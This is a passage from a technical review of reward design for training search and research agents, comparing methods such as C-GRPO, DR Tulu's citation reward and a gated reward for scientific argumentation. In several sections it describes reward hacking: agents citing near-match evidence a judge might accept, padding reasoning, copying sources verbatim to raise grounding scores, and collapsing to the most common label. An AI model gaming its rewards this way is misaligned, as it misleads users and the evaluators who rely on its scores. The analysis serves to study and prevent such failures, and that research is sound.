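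| Identification | The response names every entity in the fact | Skipping the early links |
| Support | Text from the cited pages fully supports the fact | Inventing names or facts |
| Connection | A chain of supported facts links it to the answer | Citing things that fit one clue but have nothing to do with the answer |

A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, does the first two checks, and a simple graph search does the third. The rubric score is the share of facts that pass all three. The program reads at most 20 cited URLs, so an agent can't raise its score by citing hundreds of pages.

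The support check is looser than RSAT's in one respect. The judge reads the text from all the cited pages together, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence isn't penalized. The identification check is also lenient, because the names don't have to match the true ones in the dataset. An attempt can therefore reach a wrong answer and still have a high rubric score.

Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with human judgments on ten attempts. The judge agreed with them on 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 facts. But the attempts came from a model that had only been through SFT, so the comparison can't show whether the agent later learned to exploit the judge during reinforcement learning.

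### The reward

Let a be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s be the attempt's rubric score divided by the highest in its group. The reward is

R = (1 − α)·a + α·a·s

Attempts with format errors, or that exceed the limits on tokens or tool calls, score 0. With the chosen α of 0.3, the rewards are:

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer, no evidence | 0 |
| Wrong answer, best evidence in the group | 0 |
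| Right answer, no evidence | 0.7 |
| Right answer, half the best rubric score | 0.85 |
| Right answer, best evidence in the group | 1 |
| Right answer, best evidence, broken format or too long | 0 |

A right answer earns the full reward of 1 if no other attempt in its group establishes more facts. For example, a right answer that establishes four of ten facts earns 1 if four is the highest count in the group. Wrong attempts are included when finding the highest count, so a wrong attempt with eight facts would reduce that reward to 0.85, even though the wrong attempt itself earns nothing.

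As with a format gate, the agent can learn about quality from a group only if at least two attempts pass, which here means two right answers. If each of eight attempts has a 15% chance of being right, about 27% of groups have no right answer and 38% have exactly one, so the agent can learn to cite better from only about a third of groups. A model that is often wrong therefore learns mostly to get answers right, and citations affect its training more as its accuracy improves.

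### Results with short and long contexts

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, after SFT on 832 examples. Each group had eight attempts of up to 64,000 tokens. They tested the agents with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens on four benchmarks of difficult search questions: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA. The table shows the average accuracy across the four benchmarks.

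| Training | 4B, 64k tokens | 4B, 128k tokens | 30B, 64k tokens | 30B, 128k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| GRPO, answers only | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

Answer-only training with GRPO helped both models at the length limit used in training. When allowed to run longer, they did slightly worse than after SFT alone, apparently because they had learned to stop early. Under both GRPO and C-GRPO, the number of tool calls first fell during training because attempts that ran too long scored 0. It then kept falling under GRPO but rose under C-GRPO as the agents looked for more evidence.

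Citations changed less than accuracy did. On a set of BrowseComp questions with about ten facts each, the 30B agent established 4.5 facts after SFT, 4.0 after GRPO and 5.2 after C-GRPO. The C-GRPO agent also cited more pages than the GRPO agent, 4.3 compared with 3.5. It took fewer shortcuts, but about half the facts still lacked a supported link to the answer.

In one published example, the C-GRPO agent reached the right answer but stretched its evidence. The question describes a spy who blew his cover to a group of foreign officers in Asia. The agent found a page that said an old acquaintance had recognized him. It noted the difference in its reasoning but cited the page anyway. It also dated this "second" detection five years before the first. Zhang and colleagues present the attempt as rigorous verification, but a reward for covering every clue encourages the agent to cite near matches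 that the judge might accept.

*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival method, compared C-GRPO with answer-only GRPO on the same base models but with different training data. C-GRPO led by an average of 1.3 points across five benchmarks for the 4B model and 1.8 for the 30B, but it did worse than answer-only GRPO on the newest benchmark at both sizes. Authors usually tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, which could explain some of the gap between the two papers. C-GRPO's advantage still looks real, though probably smaller than the 6 to 8 points originally reported at the longer limit.

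### How much weight evidence should have

Zhang and colleagues tried four values of α with the 4B model. For each value, the table shows the average accuracy at 128k tokens and the advantages in an example group with four wrong answers, two right answers without evidence and two right answers with full evidence.

| α | Wrong | Right, no evidence | Right, full evidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
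| 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 28.7 |
| 0.1 | −1.00 | +0.89 | +1.10 | 30.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.97 | +0.63 | +1.31 | 36.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.90 | +0.30 | +1.51 | 32.4 |

They attribute the decline at α = 0.5 to distraction from finding the right answer. A wrong answer never outscores a right one at any of these values, so the distraction must be indirect. A larger α weakens the reinforcement of right answers that lack evidence, and some of those answers may come from searches worth repeating.

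When every answer in a group is right, GRPO's normalization cancels α as it does any other weight, so the 5.8-point jump between α = 0.1 and α = 0.3 is surprisingly large. No repeated training runs are reported, so the sweep is better evidence for a moderate weight than for 0.3 in particular.

### Paying for evidence behind wrong answers

The most useful ablation removes the correctness gate and gives the rubric reward to every attempt. This lowered the 4B model's average from 36.6 to 27.1, below both answer-only GRPO and SFT alone. Verma's ungated search agent also did worse than the gated one, but this ablation has published scores, and they show a large gap.

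Zhang and colleagues explain that, without the gate, wrong attempts can receive positive advantages when few others succeed. Suppose one of eight attempts is right with full evidence, two are wrong with equally good evidence, and five run too long. The two wrong attempts each receive a reward of 0.3 and an advantage of +0.3, whereas the gate would lower their advantage to −0.4. Early in training, when many attempts run too long, the ungated reward trains the agent to finish with a well-cited wrong answer.

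Without the connection check, the average fell to 31.9, and the agents learned to collect entities that matched isolated clues. Without the identification check, the average fell to 34.3, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

### What the gate throws away

The gate's obvious drawback is that it gives no credit for good searches when the final answer is wrong. An agent may identify the hospital, the city and the highway, then misread the last page and name the wrong authority. It earns 0, the same as an agent that immediately guessed wrong. If another attempt in the group is correct, training also makes all of the agent's good searches less likely.

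Wrong attempts often contain useful work. Luo and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 320 questions and measured what share of the required evidence each attempt found. The median was 42% for attempts with right answers and 26% for those with wrong ones.

*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) presents E-GRPO, which, unlike C-GRPO, gives wrong answers partial credit for the entities the agent found. The paper reports better accuracy than GRPO. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, E-GRPO did better than GRPO in three of the four combinations of model size and context length and worse in the fourth, and it did worse than C-GRPO in all four. It avoided the collapse seen with the ungated rubric reward, perhaps because it checks entities against the true ones in the dataset. An agent that pursues the wrong entities gets little credit under E-GRPO, whereas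 the rubric rewards it as long as the cited pages support its claims.

Luo and colleagues instead reward the individual search steps that first uncover a required fact, whatever the final answer. They add this reward to the usual advantage for the whole attempt, so a useful search can be reinforced even when the wrong answer at the end is discouraged. A malformed response likewise gets −1 on its last step, and the earlier searches keep their credit. On their five benchmarks, this method beat C-GRPO by an average of 3.7 points with the 4B model and 1.8 with the 30B. Their results suggest that rewarding evidence behind wrong answers causes trouble partly because GRPO spreads the reward over the entire attempt, including the wrong answer.

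### Long reports without a right answer

A correctness gate needs an answer to check. When someone asks for an overview of AI in education, many different reports could be good. DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter research agent first released in November 2025, was trained with SFT on about 16,000 examples and then with GRPO only on long-form questions like this one (Shao, Asai and colleagues, *DR Tulu*, 2026).

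The main reward is a rubric score from a judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Another model writes the first criteria for each question after a web search, then adds new ones during training by comparing the agent's attempts. The program drops any added criterion on which all attempts score the same, then keeps up to five of the rest, choosing those whose scores have the largest standard deviations. It therefore selects criteria for their effective weight, as defined earlier. Some criteria are negative and can, for example, penalize an agent for copying its sources word for word to make its citations look precise.

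The training signal also includes separate, ungated rewards for citations, searching and format. The format reward gives 0.5 for answer tags, 0.3 for at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one search. It reached its maximum early and contributed little after that.

A designer could imitate C-GRPO by multiplying the citation reward by the rubric score. The score would need a floor at 0, because negative criteria can push it below 0, and better citations would then lower a bad report's reward. Even with a floor, the gate would only be as reliable as the judge, whereas C-GRPO can compare a short answer with a known one.

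The idea of crediting useful searches carries over to reports. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards each search or page visit for the new support it adds to the rubric's criteria, and needs no reference answer. Adding this to GRPO raised an 8B agent's average score over four report-writing benchmarks from 58.2 to 61.7.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

For each claim in a report, the judge assigns two scores. Recall is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited snippets support the claim fully, partly or not at all. Precision is 1 if they are relevant and 0 if not. A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1, and a recall of 1 if it needs no citation or 0 if it does. The program computes F1 for each claim and averages the results. It then adds citation validity, the share of cited snippet identifiers that exist:

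citation reward = 0.6·(average F1) + 0.4·validity

Suppose a report makes four claims, and every citation uses a different identifier.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Needs a citation but has none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cites an invented identifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average F1 is 0.42, and two of the three identifiers exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.67 ≈ 0.52. Because validity is added as a separate term, a report that cites only real but irrelevant snippets still earns a reward of 0.4.

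On ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 65.3 after SFT to 90.5 after reinforcement learning, and recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a different model from the one that computed the training reward, so these gains are better evidence of real improvement than RSAT's faithfulness scores.

A good citation score may not show that the citations support a report's main claims. In a published report on a gene variant, the agent often states its own conclusion and then adds a tagged sentence that restates a source. In one passage, the agent concludes that the variant probably makes a protein overactive, but the tagged sentence says only that a database lists the variant as pathogenic. The SFT examples have the same pattern, so it didn't originate in reinforcement learning. If the scorer treats the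 tagged sentence as the claim, the citation can earn full marks without supporting the conclusion.

### Turning the citation reward off

Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 updates because it had levelled off and the judge calls slowed training. To test its value, they continued training from that point to update 1,300, both with and without it. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without, and the ScholarQA-CS2 scores were nearly equal (86.4 and 86.7). They conclude that the rubric reward produced most of the gains.

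The test can't show that the citation reward was unnecessary, because both runs had already trained with it for 650 updates. In the main run, citation performance eventually dropped, and the team switched the reward back on from update 3,350 until training ended at update 4,000. By then the agent had trained for 2,700 updates without it, about four times as long as in the test. A skill can last for a while after its reward is removed, so a short ablation may end before the decline appears. An engineer who drops a citation reward should keep measuring citations separately.

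## Scientific argumentation: a gate that closes gradually

Most of the gates described so far test something definite, such as whether a file opens or an answer is right. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona use a gate that closes gradually as a model's reasoning gets shorter or shares less with its source. Verma's gate was also smooth, but it depended on the answer. In a paper dated September 2025 and posted in November 2026, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona trained two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, to work with scientific arguments.

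### Seven tasks and four rewards

Four of the tasks have short answers. In claim detection, the model reads the numbered sentences of a grant abstract and lists the numbers of those that make a verifiable claim, for example "0,2,5". In evidence detection, it decides whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Evidence classification drops the "neither" option. Stance detection asks whether an author's reply concedes a reviewer's point, disputes it or makes no argument. The other three require longer text: a rebuttal to a reviewer, a summary of several reviews, and an answer based on passages from a paper.

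Training began with SFT on 3,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw each correct answer and wrote a few sentences of reasoning to justify it. GRPO followed, with eight rollouts per question and this reward:

R = (w₁·answer + w₂·faithfulness + w₃·attribution + w₄·format)·g

The answer score is exact match for labels, F1 for lists and ROUGE-L for longer text. Faithfulness combines three NLI scores: whether the answer is grounded (weight 0.5), whether the intermediate reasoning is consistent (0.3) and whether the answer fits the reasoning (0.2). Attribution is the share of the reasoning's tokens that a program can trace to the source. The format score checks the tags and penalizes text outside them. The paper doesn't give the weights for combining these four scores.

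### The gate in numbers

The gate g multiplies two logistic factors:

g = σ(0.2·(L − τ))·σ(8·C)

L is the length of the reasoning and C is its overlap with the source. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona chose the constants 0.2 and 8 in preliminary experiments, but they don't state τ, the unit of length or the formula for overlap. In the table, L is assumed to be a number of tokens and C a share between 0 and 1.

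| Length of reasoning | No overlap | 25% overlap | 50% overlap | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens below τ | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Exactly τ | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 tokens above τ | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 20 tokens above τ | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The overlap factor never falls below 0.5, because C cannot be negative and σ(0) is 0.5, so a model that ignores the source loses at most half its reward. If every rollout in a group ignored the source equally, GRPO's usual normalization would cancel even that loss. At 25% overlap the factor is already 0.88, and common words such as "the" and "of" might supply much of that overlap if the program counts them. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona say that a high reward requires "substantial overlap with source material", but their formula gives one for much less. Subtracting a threshold from C would help. For example,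 σ(8·(C − 0.3)) is 0.08 at no overlap and 0.83 at 50%.

The length factor does close fairly abruptly. It rises from 0.12 to 0.88 over 20 tokens, so it works almost like a hard gate. Once all the rollouts are well past τ and share much of their wording with the source, the whole gate is nearly constant and hardly affects training.

Because the gate multiplies the whole score, it can also score a wrong answer higher than a right one. Suppose the four weights are equal. A concise output with the right answer scores 3.3 before the gate, but its reasoning is 10 tokens below τ with 50% overlap, so the gate cuts its score to 0.39. Another output that copies the source at length and gives the wrong answer scores 2.3 before the gate and 2.26 after.

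### Padding and copying

Adding 20 tokens to reasoning that is 10 tokens too short multiplies the length factor by about seven, regardless of their content. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports this kind of padding in a model that wrote critiques. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and the reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its final judgments fell. Padding should stay modest under Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona's gate, because the factor is almost 1 once the reasoning is 20 tokens past τ.

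Copying from the source increases the reward more, because a copied sentence adds length and overlap, which raise both factors, and it also raises the attribution score. It will usually score well with an NLI model too, since a text entails itself. The prompts include an instruction not to copy long passages, but no part of the reward enforces it.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show how much a model can copy. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on a single reward, the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages support.

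| Qwen3.5-9B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 |
| Share of words copied (%) | 38.8 | 72.8 |
| Length of answer (words) | 74 | 14 |
| Exact match | 45.5 | 27.6 |

A minimum length would have discouraged the 14-word answers, but a model could meet it by copying more. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona do include an answer reward, which should limit the damage to accuracy.

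When Pham and colleagues subtracted a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Their own method gives a sentence no credit if at least half its words lie in verbatim matches of five or more words, or if the question alone supports it. It also computes a separate advantage for each sentence. Over five datasets, the average copied share fell from 28% to 22%, and exact match stayed within a point of its original level.

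### Format outside the gate

In this reward, format is a weighted component, so an output with stray text after its tags loses some format points and keeps the rest. The gate may still act when the reasoning tags are missing. If the program finds no reasoning in that case, L is 0. With τ at 20 tokens, g would be 0.009, and the output would lose nearly all its reward. An output without an answer tag would lose its format and answer points, but that wouldn't close the gate.

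### Removing one reward at a time

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona trained the 1B model for 1.5 epochs with all four rewards, then with each one removed in turn. The table gives accuracy and F1 for the short-answer tasks and ROUGE-L for rebuttals.

| Reward | Claim detection | Evidence detection | Evidence classification | Stance detection | Rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 84.75 / 82.5 | 71.0 / 43.2 | 68.75 / 71.1 | 53.25 / 54.9 | 14.75 |
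| No answer | 61.5 / 66.7 | 51.5 / 22.7 | 7.5 / 12.2 | 34.0 / 16.9 | 7.65 |
| No attribution | 59.0 / 83.4 | 99.5 / 33.3 | 43.0 / 44.2 | 55.5 / 50.7 | 19.54 |
| No format | 75.5 / 85.3 | 94.5 / 32.4 | 58.5 / 56.8 | 59.0 / 57.3 | 19.68 |
| No faithfulness | 99.0 / 95.4 | 99.5 / 33.3 | 62.5 / 49.7 | 58.0 / 55.4 | 20.68 |

The answer reward is essential. Removing either the attribution or the format reward improved rebuttals but worsened evidence classification. In claim detection, accuracy fell while F1 rose slightly. Accuracy there is presumably the share of lists that are exactly right, while F1 gives credit for partly right lists. If so, more lists contained an error, but the errors were smaller.

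A format reward can have side effects elsewhere too. *Beyond Correctness* compared two versions of the search agent Search-R1, one trained with a format reward and one without. They were about equally accurate, but the version with the format reward often went straight to its next search without discussing what it had found. It scored 36% for using retrieved information faithfully, against 61% for the other version.

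The last row is the most surprising because removing the faithfulness reward improved claim detection on both measures. In evidence detection, accuracy rose but F1 fell. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona suggest that a model without this constraint may exploit weaknesses in the metrics instead of learning to reason. They kept the reward because, following earlier work, they expect it to reduce logical errors and keep the model's reasoning consistent with its output.

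### How one label can score 99.5%

The fall in F1 supports their explanation for evidence detection. For tasks with labels, F1 is the average of the scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the test set, 196 of the 200 sentences neither support nor contradict the claim. A model that always answered "neither" would be right 98% of the time, but its average F1 would be 33.0 because it would score 0 on the other two labels.

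The reported 99.5% and 33.25 are exactly what this strategy would produce if only one sentence in 200 had another label. The ablations therefore probably used a slightly different sample from the one the paper describes. In either sample, the ten-point fall in F1 depends heavily on how the model labeled a few sentences.

The same behavior is easy to spot when the labels are balanced. Without the answer reward, the model scored 34.0% on stance detection, with an F1 of 16.9. It would get exactly those scores by labeling every reply non-argumentative, since 68 of the 200 replies are. On another task, giving one fixed label scores 99.5%.

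The training reward has the same weakness as the accuracy score. "Neither" is the right answer for 246 of the 250 evidence-detection examples in the training split, so a model that always answers "neither" earns the full answer reward on about 98% of them. Because all its rollouts give the same answer, GRPO has no better answer to reinforce when "neither" is wrong.

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a model trained to predict hospital readmissions. Without class-balanced batches, the model predicted readmission for 6% of patients, although the true rate was 22%. An NLI-based score for its explanations rose from 0.057 to 0.080, because negative predictions are easier to ground in the evidence. A faithfulness reward may therefore encourage a model to give the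 most common label. Balanced batches prevented the collapse in that study, but evidence detection would also need more data, because balancing its training set would mean repeating the same four sentences.

### Claim detection and a possible conflict

Claim detection fits the metric-exploitation theory less well, because F1 rose from 82.5 to 95.4 and the correct list differs from one abstract to the next. Shortcuts are still possible. The labels come from *NSF-SciFy* (Rao, You and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of claims that Claude 3.5 extracted from grant abstracts. A check of 120 grants found that the extracted claims were mostly correct but that Claude had missed some. A model that agrees with these labels 99% of the time has probably learned some of Claude's omissions. In the one example that Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona print, the two correct sentences come first and most of the others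 announce future work, so a model could choose sentences by their position or reject those containing "will". But it could use these cues with or without a faithfulness reward.

The faithfulness reward may instead have interfered with the answers. Up to 70% of it depends on comparing the answer with other text, and in claim detection the answer is a list such as "0,1". Unless the program first turns the list into a sentence, an NLI model can't sensibly judge whether a passage entails it. *Beyond Correctness* found that an NLI model often rejected short answers that followed from the reasoning, and used a text match instead. Gemini's reasoning is also written to avoid naming the label, which makes the comparison even harder.

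A noisy score like this does the most harm when all eight rollouts list the right sentences, because GRPO then magnifies the noise, as in the earlier football example. *EFRame* (2025) uses yes-or-no rewards where possible to avoid this problem.

Faithfulness rewards have lowered accuracy in other studies. When *Beyond Correctness* applied one from the start of training, exact match averaged 43.3%, compared with 44.7% when the reward was phased in after the first epoch. Faithfulness weights above 0.05 also reduced accuracy when the answer reward had a weight of 1. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that matched their internal computation. That reward alone lowered accuracy on two of three tasks. In RSAT, one model's F1 was slightly higher without the faithfulness reward.

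The two goals don't have to conflict, though. In *GRACE* (2026), adding a reward for faithful reasoning steps to an F1 reward improved both F1 and faithfulness in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The faithfulness reward came from a model trained to judge reasoning steps, which suits the task better than applying an NLI model to a list of numbers.

### An unusually weak comparison

Alternatively, the model with all four rewards may have been a poor baseline. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona also trained 1B models for a separate experiment on written reasoning, whose conditions included SFT alone and what appears to be the same full reward.

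| 1B model | Claim detection | Evidence detection | Rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 93.5 / 97.6 | 95.0 / 32.5 | 20.54 |
| All four rewards, reward ablation | 84.75 / 82.5 | 71.0 / 43.2 | 14.75 |
| All four rewards, reasoning experiment | 95.5 / 98.2 | 99.5 / 33.3 | 20.24 |
| No faithfulness | 99.0 / 95.4 | 99.5 / 33.3 | 20.68 |

The two results with all four rewards differ from each other about as much as the results with and without the faithfulness reward do. The reasoning experiment's model also scored 99.5% with an F1 of 33.3 on evidence detection, so a model can settle on the most common label even with the faithfulness reward. The F1 of 32.5 after SFT alone suggests that the model was already missing the rare labels.

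The rebuttal results suggest the same thing. Removing any one of the attribution, format or faithfulness rewards raised ROUGE-L back to about 20, roughly its level after SFT. A weak baseline would explain these three similar improvements more simply than all three rewards being harmful.

The baseline probably averages at least two runs rather than being a single unlucky one, since its 68.75% on evidence classification would mean 137.5 correct answers out of 200. The rows with a reward removed could each be one run. The two experiments may also have trained for different lengths of time. Several runs of each variant, all starting from the same SFT model, would show whether the faithfulness reward lowers claim detection. Evidence detection would also need a test set with many more supporting and contradicting sentences.
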